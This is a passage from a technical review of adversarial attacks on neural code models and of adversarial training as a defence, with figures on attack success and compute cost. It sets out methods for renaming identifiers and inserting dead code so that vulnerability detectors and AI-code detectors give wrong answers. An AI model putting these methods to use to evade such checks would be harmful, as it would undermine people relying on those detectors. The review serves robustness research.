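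A gradient step can break the constraints, for example by selecting more than *k* sites. After each step, the method therefore projects the values, moving them to the nearest ones that satisfy the constraints. Suppose *k* = 1 and a step leaves three sites with the values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 1.6. Subtracting 0.2 from each gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 1. In general, the method subtracts the same amount from every value, sets negative results to 0 and caps the rest at 1. It finds the right amount to subtract by repeatedly halving an interval. It projects the token choices in the same way, so that the values at each site add up to 1. At the end, it treats the values as probabilities and draws an actual program from them.

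Srikant and colleagues compare two ways of organising the steps. Joint optimisation updates the sites and tokens together, while alternating optimisation improves the sites with the tokens fixed, then the tokens with the sites fixed. Each alternating round takes about twice as much computation, but three rounds were enough, while the joint method needed about ten.

They also found that the loss changes very unevenly as *z* and *u* vary, so the gradient at a single point can be misleading. To smooth the loss, they average it over ten points that differ from the current one by small random amounts. In their experiments, varying only the token choices, not the sites, was enough.

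They tested the attacks on a seq2seq model that predicts function names, using 2,800 Python and 2,300 Java programs for which the model originally got the whole name right. The attack success rate here is the share of correct output tokens that become wrong:

| Search | Python, *k* = 1 | Python, *k* = 5 | Java, *k* = 1 | Java, *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sites and tokens | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
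| Random sites, gradient-chosen tokens | 19.87% | 37.50% | 22.93% | 33.16% |
| Joint optimisation | 23.32% | 41.95% | 23.26% | 33.65% |
| Alternating optimisation | 23.16% | 43.53% | 25.95% | 33.41% |
| Joint, with smoothing | 23.95% | 48.70% | 26.71% | 38.30% |
| Alternating, with smoothing | 30.25% | 51.68% | 29.08% | 40.53% |

The best method, alternating optimisation with smoothing, clearly beats the random-site baseline, but much of the gain comes from smoothing. On Python with one site, alternating optimisation adds 3.3 points over the baseline and smoothing adds another 7.1. On Java with five sites, alternating optimisation without smoothing makes almost no difference.

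One example is a Python method that copies its keyword arguments onto an object. The model correctly predicts `call`. The prediction stays the same when the baseline renames the loop variable `key` to `save`, and when the optimised search renames the parameter `a` to `copies`. With smoothing, the search renames `a` to `datetime`, and the prediction changes to `create`.

The baseline may also be weaker than the attack it is meant to represent. Srikant and colleagues describe it as picking a site at random and then optimising the token, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues' algorithm tries all eight rewrites and keeps the most damaging result, which involves some choice of where to attack. Leaving this choice out of the baseline could therefore account for part of the improvement.

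The random attack in the first row scores zero largely because it picks both the sites and the tokens at random, without comparing alternatives. The test programs are also relatively easy for the model, which got every token of their names right. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' random attacker chooses random words too, but it keeps the worst of eight rewrites and is run on all test programs, including those on which the model is unsure. It cut the F1 of their seq2seq model on Java from 37.8 to 29.5, so the zero in the first row doesn't show that random edits are harmless. Even given the weak attack and the easier programs, an exact zero across thousands of programs with five random changes each is surprising.

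Each additional site helps the attacker less. The best method's success rate on Python is about 50% with five sites and about 60% with twenty. The method also doesn't depend much on print statements, which could count as legitimate evidence about a function's name. Without them, it succeeds on 26.46% of tokens with one site and 51.24% with five. Srikant and colleagues also used their attack for training, which a later section covers.

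### Searching without gradients

An attacker often has no access to gradients, for example when a model runs on someone else's server. Many program changes also have no useful gradient.

The simplest alternative is to try many random changes. Bielik and Vechev do this, although they call their method a greedy search. A greedy search would keep the best change so far and build on it, but their method starts afresh each time and picks at random from the permitted changes. Of the 1,300 versions it tries at test time, 1,000 change only names or constants, and the other 300 also change the program's structure.

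Five ordinarily trained type-inference models got between 82.6% and 89.3% of types right on unmodified code, but only 44.9% to 52.4% of their predictions stayed correct through all 1,300 of the search's attempts. A GGNN, for example, fell from 86.7% to 52.1%. The search uses no information about which changes matter, so a better one could only lower these robust scores.

MHM (Metropolis-Hastings Modifier) makes better use of its attempts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* and based it on Metropolis-Hastings, a standard method for sampling from complicated probability distributions. As *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) describes it, MHM picks an identifier, proposes a new name, and accepts or rejects the change according to the model's class probabilities. A Metropolis-Hastings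 search always accepts a change that improves its score and sometimes accepts one that makes it worse. If the score is the probability that the model gives to wrong answers, and a new name would halve it, the search accepts that name half the time. This helps it move on from names that score well at first but don't lead to better ones.

The review *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) reports that MHM achieved success rates of 46.4% against an LSTM and 54.7% against ASTNN, a network based on syntax trees. Both models classified programs by what they do.

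The choice of site matters for MHM too. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) found that replacing a single identifier could fool the models on many programs. In code summarisation, however, the success rate depended on the kind of statement that contained the identifier, ranging from 27.12% for `throw` statements to 88.81% for the category that the study calls "Method". This supports Srikant and colleagues' view that an attacker should choose the site as carefully as the replacement.

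ALERT, the attack by Yang and colleagues that looks for natural names, uses a genetic search. It maintains a population of versions of the program, each with a different set of new names. It creates more versions by combining the names from two existing ones or changing a name at random, and keeps those for which the model is least confident of the correct answer. This can find names that do little damage individually but a lot together. Like MHM, ALERT needs the model's confidence as well as its prediction.

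### Choosing names by frequency

*STRATA* (Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly, 2020) needs no search. It describes a pattern in the embeddings that code2seq learns. Subtokens that are rare in the training data have short embedding vectors, more frequent ones have longer vectors, and the most frequent have short ones again. A plausible explanation is that the model has few examples from which to learn a very rare subtoken, while a subtoken that occurs everywhere does little to distinguish one method from another.

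Subtokens with long embedding vectors tend to have a large effect on the prediction. STRATA therefore picks a local variable at random and renames it using a random subtoken from those with the longest vectors. It repeats that subtoken five times to form the new name, such as `missionMissionMissionMissionMission`. Code2seq adds up the vectors of up to five subtokens in a name, so the repetition makes the combined vector five times as long. An attacker who can't read the embeddings can instead use a list of frequent subtokens from the training data.

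On methods with at least one local variable, this lowered the F1 of a code2seq model trained on a small Java dataset from 36.9 to 21.4. Using frequencies instead of vector lengths lowered it to 23.1. The lists also work across datasets. The F1 of a model trained on a much larger Java collection fell from 60.8 to 36.0 with names based on its own embeddings, and to 37.3 with names based on the first model's embeddings.

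After less than five minutes of preparation, STRATA generated adversarial versions of 20,000 programs within seconds on a computer without a graphics processor. The gradient-based method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues took several hours on the same machine.

Springer and colleagues also report that STRATA does more damage than gradient-based renaming. Over all test methods, it cut code2seq's F1 from 42.5 to 31.6, whereas Ramakrishnan and colleagues' renaming attack cut it from 41.4 to 38.9. But STRATA uses names made of five subtokens, while the gradient attack uses a single token. When Springer and colleagues used only one subtoken on the small Java model, F1 fell only from 36.9 to 36.2. Most of STRATA's advantage on that model therefore seems to come from the long names. A fair test would let the gradient search choose five subtokens as well.

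### Which searches can change a program's structure?

A gradient can suggest a better name because every name has an entry in the one-hot vector. It has no such entry for "swap these two statements". Searches that change structure therefore have to enumerate, sample or generate candidates and then test them:

| Search | What it uses from the model | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| DAMP (Yefet and colleagues) | Gradients | One variable name, existing or newly declared |
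| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | Gradients and loss | Structure from a fixed list of eight rewrites, and the words in it |
| Srikant and colleagues | Gradients | Names, Boolean constants and inserted statements |
| Bielik and Vechev | Predictions | Names, constants and structure |
| MHM (Zhang and colleagues) | Class probabilities | Names only |
| ALERT (Yang and colleagues) | Class probabilities | Names of local variables only |
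| STRATA (Springer and colleagues) | Embeddings, or nothing | Names of local variables only |

Some newer attacks search over program structure more systematically. The review *Security of Language Models for Code* describes an attack on models that identify a program's author. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose semantics-preserving transformations, exploring the most promising sequences further than the others, and it misled the models 99% of the time. CODA, from *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023), finds reference programs whose label differs from the target program's, then changes the target's structure and names to be more like theirs.

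*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to propose the changes. Its attack, STRIKE, divides a program into small blocks and uses the language model to generate ten rewrites of each. It first adds dead code, then tries different control structures, such as another kind of loop, and finally reorders independent statements. At each stage it discards code that doesn't parse, gives priority to rewrites that resemble the original, and keeps the combination that most reduces the code model's confidence in the correct answer. If the prediction is still correct, it then renames identifiers.

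On clone detection, STRIKE overturned an average of 35.5% of correct predictions by CodeBERT and two similar models, compared with 24.6% for CODA and 17.9% for ALERT, which only renames variables. On vulnerability detection, STRIKE overturned 98.5%, though those models were weak, with only about 64% accuracy before the attack. The attacks also choose names differently, so structural changes don't explain the whole gap. But Duan and colleagues found that removing either the structural stage or the renaming stage made STRIKE less effective.

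This wider search is more likely to change what the program does, because a language model can introduce a subtle error, whereas a renaming tool can follow simple rules that keep the program equivalent. Duan and colleagues check all the results with static rules, but they could run the programs only for part of the vulnerability dataset, and they don't claim that the rewritten programs are always equivalent to the originals.

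## How is the search fitted into training, and what does it cost in compute?

The searches described so far attack a trained network with fixed weights. During training, the weights change after every batch, the small group of programs that the network processes between two updates. As the toy example showed, this can change which version of a program is the worst. Taken literally, the min-max objective therefore requires a new search for each program in every epoch (one pass through the training data), which may mean 10 or 20 searches per program.

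### The full training loop

With the search of Ramakrishnan and colleagues as the inner maximisation, a literal version of the loop would do the following for each batch:

1. Parse each program into a syntax tree.
2. Apply every permitted sequence of rewrites to the tree. This gives a set of sketches.
3. Convert each sketch into the network's input format, such as a list of subtokens or a sample of tree paths, and store it as a tensor (an array of numbers).
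4. Run the network forwards and backwards on each sketch, and use the gradient to fill the holes.
5. Run the network on each completed program and keep the one with the highest loss.
6. Run the network forwards and backwards on this worst version, and update the weights.

Ordinary training can parse and convert the original programs once, before training starts, and then repeat only the last step on them.

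The first three steps are awkward to run inside a training loop because they need separate software. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use Spoon to rewrite Java and Astor to rewrite Python, and code2seq needs another program to extract the tree paths. If the loop called these tools for every batch, the graphics processors would probably be idle much of the time.

Bielik and Vechev measured how much longer structural edits take than renaming variables or replacing constants. Their software renames variables and replaces constants directly in the tensors, because these edits leave the program's structure unchanged. Applying one such edit to every program in the training set takes 0.1 seconds. Applying a structural edit to every program takes 7 seconds, because the software has to turn the tensors back into programs, change the programs, and convert them again. They try 20 modifications of each training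 example in every epoch, which would add 2 seconds per epoch if all were renamings and 140 seconds if all were structural. Even 140 seconds is manageable, but their main experiments use only 1,000 training programs.

A parser gives the same tree whatever the network's weights are, so steps 1 to 3 can run in advance if the list of rewrites is short enough. The best words for the holes depend on the weights, so a researcher can save time on steps 4 and 5 only by doing them less often or less thoroughly.

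### The shortcuts of Ramakrishnan and colleagues

Before training, Ramakrishnan and colleagues generate all the sketches and store them in the network's input format. They can then fill a hole by just replacing a token in a tensor, even if the sketch wraps the whole method in a try/catch statement.

Storing the sketches slightly reduces variety. The local variable to rename is chosen at random only once, so the network presumably sees new names for that variable throughout training, while the other variables keep theirs. Bielik and Vechev instead draw new modifications in every epoch.

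Storing all the sketches is possible only because the attacker in training is limited to one rewrite (*k* = 1). Each method then has at most eight sketches, compared with 32,768 for *k* = 5. A training set of 150,000 methods would have about 4.9 billion sketches at *k* = 5. At the speed that Ramakrishnan and colleagues report for their test programs, generating these would take 170 days, and filling their holes once with code2seq would take more than five years. They justify the limit by showing experimentally that their models trained with *k* = 1 also became more robust to five rewrites.

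As another shortcut, the software fills the holes in all the sketches at once and reuses those words until the next refresh. It refreshes them after every epoch for seq2seq and every two epochs for code2seq. Since seq2seq trains for 10 epochs and code2seq for 20, each model gets about ten sets of words. The words become outdated between refreshes because the model's weights keep changing. With batches of 32, for example, the weights would change almost 4,700 times per epoch.

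The researchers also trained on a random 150,000 methods from each of the four datasets, which originally contained between about 408,000 and 694,000 training methods each. They say this had a minimal effect on the models' performance.

### One rewrite for the whole batch

The last shortcut changes the objective. The algorithm is supposed to find the worst rewrite for each program, but in training the software picks the single rewrite that gives the highest total loss over the batch and applies it to every program in that batch.

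Suppose that a batch has two programs and the attacker has two rewrites, with these losses:

| | Add dead code | Insert a print statement | Worst for this program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Program B | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Total | 4 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Choosing separately for each program gives a total loss of 6.5. Choosing once for the batch gives 4.5, because the print statement has the higher total. Program A then contributes a version with a loss of only 1, and the network learns little from it about dead code. In general, for programs *i* and rewrites *t*,

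$$\max_t \sum_i L_{i,t} \;\le\; \sum_i \max_t L_{i,t}$$

and the two sides are equal only if one rewrite is the worst, or ties for the worst, for every program in the batch.

The earlier attacks on code2seq suggest that the gap is large, since choosing the worst rewrite for each method did far more damage than applying any single rewrite to every method. Sharing one choice across a batch also makes rewrites that apply to few methods less likely to be chosen. Most methods have no `while` loop, so unrolling loops will rarely have the highest total in a batch, even if it would be the most damaging rewrite for a few of the methods.

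This shortcut may not save much computation. Finding the total loss for each rewrite requires running the network on every version of every program in the batch, which already gives the individual losses. Picking the highest one for each program would then take almost no extra work. The shared choice may mainly have made the software simpler, since it can store and load each batch with one kind of rewrite.

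The published method only loosely approximates the min-max objective. During training, the attacker applies one rewrite per program, uses the same rewrite across the batch, fills its hole with a guess from a single gradient step, and keeps that guess for one or two epochs. Each of these shortcuts can only lower the loss the attacker finds, so evidence of robustness has to come from attacks on the trained model. Ramakrishnan and colleagues don't test the shortcuts separately, so it is unclear how much each one reduces robustness.

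### Mixing clean and adversarial programs

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also don't train on the adversarial loss alone. To protect the clean score, they minimise a weighted sum:

$$\lambda\, L_{\text{clean}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{adv}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.4$$

Here *L*_clean is the loss on the original program and *L*_adv the loss on the version the attacker found. A *λ* of 1 would be ordinary training, and a *λ* of 0 would be the min-max objective as Mądry and colleagues state it. In the toy example, the loss was 0.22 with the name `total` and 3.00 with `maxSeen`, so the mixed loss is 0.4 × 0.22 + 0.6 × 3.00 = 1.89, almost all of it from the adversarial version. As the network learns to handle such names, the two losses move closer together and the clean program contributes a larger share of the mixed loss.

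The value 0.4 came from a grid search, which tries several values and keeps the best. This adds to the compute needed because each value requires its own adversarial training run.

Yefet and colleagues add the losses on the clean and adversarial programs, which gives them equal weight. Bielik and Vechev use only the adversarial loss. Their model can still train on the clean program, because the attacker is allowed to change nothing, but this happens only if every modification the search tries has a lower loss.

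### Three schedules with the same name

Papers use the term "adversarial training" for at least three training schedules. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, a 2025 survey of code models, describes it as a form of data augmentation in which developers add adversarial examples to the training set. That description fits some of the methods much better than others.

The most demanding schedule is to run a new attack on each batch against the current weights. Yefet and colleagues do this in their main defence, and Bielik and Vechev also search anew in every epoch. This keeps the adversarial programs up to date, but the search has to be fast. Yefet and colleagues therefore take only one search step in training, although the attack they use to test code2vec can take two.

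Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a periodic refresh, attacking the training set at intervals and reusing the results in between. *CLAWSAT* (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, 2022) also spaces out the attacks. Its variant, called staggered adversarial training, trains the network on clean batches in every epoch and on newly attacked batches only in every *τ*-th epoch.

One-off adversarial fine-tuning attacks a fully trained network once, then trains it a little more on the results. Yefet and colleagues test this too, with a single pass over adversarial versions of the training examples. In *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2025) use it on a network that classifies code as written by a person or by a language model, so that it keeps working after someone renames a few variables or turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop. They attack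 a random 10% of the training set, partly to limit the computation. If an attack fails to change the prediction, they use the version of the program that most reduced the network's confidence in the right answer. They then fine-tune for one epoch on a mixture of 70% original and 30% adversarial programs.

One-off fine-tuning is the schedule furthest from the min-max objective, because the search is not repeated after the network has adapted. A result for one schedule is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both are called adversarial training.

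### Counting passes through the network

Yefet and colleagues report that adversarial training of code2vec takes about three times as long as ordinary training. They don't explain why, but the slowdown matches the number of passes through the network. Ordinary training runs the network forwards and backwards once per program, while their method does so three times: once on the original program to find a damaging name, once more on the original to compute its clean loss and gradient, and once on the renamed program.

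*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, a 2026 paper on adversarial training in general, attributes all the extra compute of adversarial training to the search, which computes one gradient at each of its *K* steps. Training on the adversarial example takes one more pass, for a total of *K* + 1. Yefet and colleagues use *K* = 1 and add another pass for the clean loss.

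A more efficient implementation could probably use only two passes, because the first two passes both start from the original program and a single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the name and the weights. Training with the full two-step search would take about six times as much compute as ordinary training.

The same method gives rough estimates of the slowdown from adversarial training for papers that don't report it. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so the two together take about as long as three forward passes. The table counts passes per program per epoch and includes two baselines from Ramakrishnan and colleagues. Random augmentation trains on the original program and one randomly transformed copy. The other baseline picks the worst rewrite for the batch but fills the holes with random words.

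| Training method | Passes with gradients | Passes without gradients | Estimated cost (ordinary training = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Random augmentation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Yefet and colleagues, code2vec | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues, random words | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues, code2seq | 5.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues, seq2seq | 9 | 8 | 12 |
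| Bielik and Vechev | 1 | up to 20 | up to 8 |

For seq2seq, the nine passes with gradients are one on the clean program, one on the adversarial program and seven to refill the holes (one for each rewrite except loop unrolling, which leaves no hole). Code2seq refills the holes half as often, which saves 3.5 passes per epoch. The eight passes without gradients compare the rewrites. These estimates cover only the work inside the network, not rewriting or converting programs. They also assume that every rewrite applies to every method. Many methods have no field to rename or no `true` to replace, so the actual number of passes could be lower.

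One-off fine-tuning appears to add very little compute by this count. If a network trains for 20 epochs and is then fine-tuned for one epoch, with one pass to attack each program and one to train on it, total compute rises by 10%.

But this assumes an attack that takes little compute. Yin and colleagues use a genetic search that keeps 30 versions of each program and runs for up to five generations per identifier. For a function with six identifiers, that is up to 930 predictions. They attack a tenth of the training set, so the average over the whole set is up to 93 predictions per program, about as much work as 31 epochs of ordinary training. The search also runs a second model, CodeT5, to suggest natural names. Attacking every program with this search, even once, would have taken ten times as much compute.

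### Measured times

Ramakrishnan and colleagues don't give a total training time, but they do report how long each step of their strongest attack takes at test time. For ten variants of each of 20,000 programs, applying the rewrites takes 10 minutes, filling the holes takes 120 minutes with code2seq, and running the finished programs through the network takes another 60 minutes.

The rewriting is therefore a small part of the total. At the same speeds, creating eight sketches for each of 150,000 training methods would take an hour and is needed only once. Filling the holes would take about ten and a half hours per refresh, or more than four days over ten refreshes. Refreshing after every epoch would double this to almost nine days. Both steps were probably faster in training, because the measured programs had undergone five rewrites instead of one. Even so, refilling the holes less often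 probably saved more computing time than preparing the sketches in advance, though the sketches also avoided calls to outside tools during training.

The one-hot vectors that the software uses to compute the gradient may account for part of the compute. For a method with 200 subtokens, they contain 3 million numbers, nearly all zero. Using the gradient at the embedding instead, and only at the holes, should need far less memory and might well be faster.

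Bielik and Vechev also give no total training time. They report only how long edits take to apply and that they used a single graphics card. Their complete method takes more compute than the table shows, because it trains several networks one after another, each on the examples for which the earlier ones made no prediction. They needed seven or eight networks, depending on the type, and then one more for the remaining examples. They note that ten networks take ten times as long as one. Removing unneeded edges from the program graphs adds less than a second each time the method solves the optimisation problem for this step.

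Jia and colleagues report fine-tuning for 10 epochs on four graphics processors, but not how long it took. If they attack once every *τ* epochs and each attack takes one gradient, counting passes through the model suggests that their schedule needs 1 + 2/*τ* times as much compute as ordinary training. Attacking in every epoch would triple the compute, as it does for Yefet and colleagues, and attacking in every tenth epoch would add only 20%.

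The most concrete recent figures come from *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026), which argues against retraining. It compares two defences that need extra training, RoPGen and SPACE, with one that needs none, ENBECOME. RoPGen trains on programs rewritten in other coding styles, and SPACE trains on worst-case changes to the embeddings. ENBECOME makes 100 copies of each input with small random changes to the identifiers, runs the network on all of them, and takes a majority vote.

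Han and colleagues report that ENBECOME saves up to 139,682 and 341,180 seconds of preparation, or about 39 and 95 hours. They mention RoPGen and clone detection but don't make clear which comparison each figure belongs to. Either way, the extra training took well over a day in at least one case, which is long for a network as small as CodeBERT. But the figures don't show how much slower this was than ordinary fine-tuning, and neither RoPGen nor SPACE searches for the worst actual program the way the min-max objective requires.

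ENBECOME shifts computation from training to prediction. Each prediction takes 0.724 seconds for defect detection and 1.535 seconds for clone detection, compared with 0.010 to 0.016 seconds for the retrained networks. Clone detection takes about 1.5 extra seconds per query, which would cancel the smaller saving in training time after some 92,000 queries and the larger after some 224,000. A tool that checks a large codebase could reach these totals quickly because clone detection compares pairs of functions, and 700 functions form about 245,000 pairs.

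Work on general language models has begun to report the compute used by the search more systematically. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, a 2026 paper, includes the search's arithmetic operations in its compute totals. One of its comparison methods attacks only 200 examples per round and runs for four to seven rounds, depending on the compute budget. The first round alone tests about 280,000 candidate attacks, with 11 steps of 128 candidates for each example. A similar count for code models would let researchers compare a method's robustness with that of a less compute-intensive method given the same amount of computation.

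## How much robustness do code2vec, seq2seq and code2seq gain?

Adversarial training makes code2vec much more robust but roughly triples its training time. When Yefet and colleagues attacked the model's correct predictions by renaming a single variable, they changed 94% of them before adversarial training and 31% afterwards. Seq2seq also gains a lot, but code2seq gains less than half as much as seq2seq, and nobody has established why. In all these experiments, the attack at test time resembles the one used in training, which is the easiest setting for a defence.

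### Code2vec

Yefet and colleagues used Java-large, a dataset of more than 16 million methods from 9,500 GitHub projects, and reserved 300 of the projects for testing. They kept only the test-set methods that have a variable or parameter to rename and whose names the original code2vec predicts correctly. The table shows the share of predictions for which their attack, DAMP, failed. In the columns marked `run`, the attack succeeds only if the model predicts the name `run`.

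| Defence | Renaming, any wrong answer | Renaming, `run` | Dead code, any wrong answer | Dead code, `run` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00% | 51.52% | 22.83% | 77.63% |
| Adversarial training | 68.80% | 94.48% | 99.33% | 99.98% |
| One-off adversarial fine-tuning | 13.59% | 68.94% | 31.07% | 56.64% |
| Outlier detection | 74.35% | 96.49% | 96.73% | 95.76% |
| Hiding all variable names | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

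(For dead code without a defence, the paper gives both 22.83% and the 21.83% that appeared earlier.)

Adversarial training almost eliminates the dead-code attack, but nearly a third of renaming attacks still succeed. The name of an unused variable never helps predict a method's name, so the model can learn to ignore it without losing accuracy. Ordinary variable names are harder to ignore because they carry information. A variable called `total` suggests a sum, for example, and a model that ignored it would do worse on normal code.

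That explanation assumes the training data included unused declarations. Yefet and colleagues say only that they trained on one step of their untargeted attack, and they don't specify whether it inserted declarations as well as renaming variables. If it only renamed variables, the robustness to dead code would be a side effect of learning to rely less on names in general.

The result for `run` is fairly typical of the ten target names tested. On average across the ten, 61% of predictions withstood a targeted renaming attack without a defence, and 93% did after adversarial training. But the gain varies a lot between names. The share rose from 10% to 99% for `mergeFrom`, but only from 83% to 85% for `clear`.

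### Why one-off fine-tuning does so little

One-off adversarial fine-tuning raises robustness to renaming by less than eight points. It also makes one attack easier, because an inserted declaration can make the model predict `run` on 43% of methods, up from 22%. Yefet and colleagues call the poor result surprising. The toy example with `maxSeen` and `result` suggests that this may happen because a network that learns to handle one bad name can remain vulnerable to another.

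But the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from this, because fine-tuning made only one pass and used no clean programs, while the full method used clean and adversarial programs throughout. A fairer comparison would give both schedules the same number of adversarial programs and the same mixture of losses, and vary only how often the attack is repeated.

Springer and colleagues got much better results from one-off fine-tuning, using their STRATA attack on code2seq. They generated 15 renamed versions of each training method and fine-tuned for one epoch. Under the strongest form of the attack, F1 rose from 21.4 to 36.6, close to the original model's 36.9 on unmodified code.

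DAMP has much more freedom than STRATA in choosing names, though. STRATA draws its names from a fixed list of 1,000 subtokens, and the training versions used a list of the same size, chosen in the same way. These subtokens therefore appear many times in the training set as meaningless variable names. Springer and colleagues don't mention making a new list from the fine-tuned model's embeddings. DAMP instead uses the gradient to search the vocabulary for names that still cause errors. A single round of fine-tuning can teach a model to ignore a short list of names, but making it robust to any name DAMP might find is much harder.

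### Hiding or filtering the names instead

Replacing every variable name with the "unknown" symbol makes renaming harmless by construction, so the 100% in the table needs no experiment. (For dead code, the guarantee is slightly weaker. An extra declaration still adds a few paths to the syntax tree even when its name is hidden, so it could in principle change a prediction.)

Yefet and colleagues tried hiding the names only at test time and retraining code2vec without them. Retraining works better because the network learns to use other clues. The model retrained without names has an F1 of 90.4 on these methods, and renaming can't lower it. The adversarially trained model has an F1 of 95.0 without an attack, but under attack it gets only about 65% to 69% of the methods right, depending on whether the 68.80% refers to all test methods or only to those it gets right without an attack. Hiding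 the names is therefore the better defence if renaming is the main worry and most inputs are hostile.

Outlier detection is meant to remove only the suspicious name. For each variable, it computes the distance between the name's embedding and the average embedding of all the other names and constants in the method. If the most distant variable is more than 2.7 away, it replaces that variable's name with the unknown symbol before the program is passed to code2vec. The model needs no retraining.

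Outlier detection slightly outperforms adversarial training against untargeted renaming (74.35% vs. 68.80%). Against the ten targeted renaming attacks, outlier detection averages 90% and adversarial training 93%, but they fail on different targets. When the target is `load`, 60% of predictions survive with outlier detection and 88% with adversarial training. When it is `clear`, 99% survive with outlier detection and 85% with adversarial training. Using both defences together might therefore work better than either alone, but Yefet and colleagues don't report a test of this.

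The comparison unfairly favors outlier detection, because the attacker knows the weights of code2vec but doesn't know that there is a filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could restrict the search to names within the threshold distance of 2.7, all of which the filter would let through. It is not known how many damaging names lie within that distance. Yefet and colleagues also chose the threshold by measuring robustness to the same untargeted attack on validation data. Adversarial training has no such hidden component, so its slightly lower score is probably more reliable.

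They also tested whether a smaller vocabulary would help, reasoning that rare names have unreliable embeddings and that removing them might deprive the attacker of good options. It didn't help. With the 10,000 most common names, 6.56% of predictions survived renaming, about the same as with the full vocabulary. With 50,000 or 100,000 names, only about 3% did. The attacker evidently doesn't need rare names, which fits the finding of Springer and colleagues that the rarest subtokens in code2seq have short embedding vectors and little influence.

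### Seq2seq and code2seq on four datasets

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared their full method with ordinary training and with two baselines that need less compute, random augmentation and adversarial training with random words in the holes. They trained on 150,000 methods from each of four datasets: Java-small (from the code2seq paper), the Java and Python parts of CodeSearchNet, and Py150 (another Python dataset). The table gives F1 under the worst single rewrite with gradient-chosen words.

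| Model and training | Java-small | CodeSearchNet Java | CodeSearchNet Python | Py150 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **seq2seq**, ordinary | 23.3 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 22.0 | |
| Random augmentation | 27.8 | 21.4 | 20.9 | 24.0 | 3.9 |
| Adversarial, random words | 27.5 | 30.1 | 29.8 | 33.4 | 10.5 |
| Adversarial, gradient-chosen words | 32.0 | 32.8 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 13.9 |
| **code2seq**, ordinary | 24.6 | 19.6 | 21.0 | 23.7 | |
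| Random augmentation | 23.4 | 19.7 | 20.8 | 24.4 | −0.2 |
| Adversarial, random words | 28.1 | 23.5 | 22.5 | 26.6 | 3.0 |
| Adversarial, gradient-chosen words | 31.6 | 27.5 | 23.8 | 29.5 | 5.9 |

The full method gives seq2seq and code2seq their best robust scores on every dataset. With ordinary training, code2seq scores higher under attack on all four datasets, but with the full method seq2seq does, by 0.4 points on Java-small and by between 5 and 9 points on the others. Someone who chose code2seq for its higher score on ordinary code and then trained it with the full method would end up with the less robust model.

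On Java-small, code2seq gains less from adversarial training than seq2seq does, even though the attack hurts it more. The ordinary seq2seq model loses 14.5 points under attack, and adversarial training recovers 8.7 of them, or 60%. The ordinary code2seq model loses 16.8 points, and adversarial training recovers 7.0, or 42%.

On CodeSearchNet Java, adversarial training also seems to have made seq2seq better at naming methods in general. The hardened model scores 32.8 under attack, slightly more than the 32.3 that the ordinary model scores on unmodified code, and resistance to attack alone could hardly explain that. Some of the 15.6-point gain on this dataset is therefore a gain in accuracy, so it overstates seq2seq's advantage over code2seq in robustness.

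### What does the search add?

For seq2seq, choosing the worst rewrite matters more than choosing the worst words. On CodeSearchNet Python, random augmentation gains 4.7 points, choosing the worst rewrite with random words gains 13.5, and also choosing the words by gradient gains 16.0. Choosing only the rewrite gives 84% of the full gain on that dataset, 83% on CodeSearchNet Java and 75% on Py150, but only about half on Java-small.

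For code2seq, random words provide about half of the gain on every dataset. Random augmentation does almost nothing, and on Java-small and CodeSearchNet Python it gives a slightly lower robust score than ordinary training.

Choosing words by gradient instead of at random is therefore a better use of extra compute for code2seq than for seq2seq. By the earlier estimates, it more than doubles the compute for seq2seq and adds an average of 3.4 points. For code2seq, it takes 60% more compute and adds 2.9 points, which doubles the model's gain.

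Random augmentation is weak partly because most random rewrites are harmless, so a network trained on one random rewrite per method gets mostly programs it can already handle. In the earlier tests of single rewrites on Java-small, the eight rewrites with random words lowered an ordinary seq2seq model's score by an average of only 1.5 points. When the attacker chose the worst of the eight for each method, the score fell by 8.3 points.

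But the experiment also puts augmentation at a disadvantage unrelated to searching. *Learning from Code and Non-Code Artifacts* (Henkel, 2022), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, explains that the software generates the transformed copies before training starts. The network therefore sees the same copy of each program in every epoch. In adversarial training, a program can appear with any of the eight rewrites during training. Some of the difference between the two methods may come from the greater variety in adversarial training. Drawing a new random copy for augmentation in every epoch would be an easy way to test this and would require no more passes through the network.

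An even stronger baseline might leave out the ineffective rewrites. Because the search shares one rewrite across a batch, it probably selects mostly print statements, try/catch blocks and dead code, which apply to every method and noticeably hurt the model's predictions. If so, random augmentation using only these three could come close to the results for adversarial training with random words, without any search. The published comparison can't rule this out.

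Random words are nearly enough for seq2seq, plausibly because each of these three rewrites always has the same form apart from the word in the hole. A model that reads tokens in order can learn to recognise each form and ignore the word, and training on almost any word is enough for that. But such a model might have learned to spot eight particular rewrites without becoming much less sensitive to irrelevant code in general.

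### Did adversarial training win every time?

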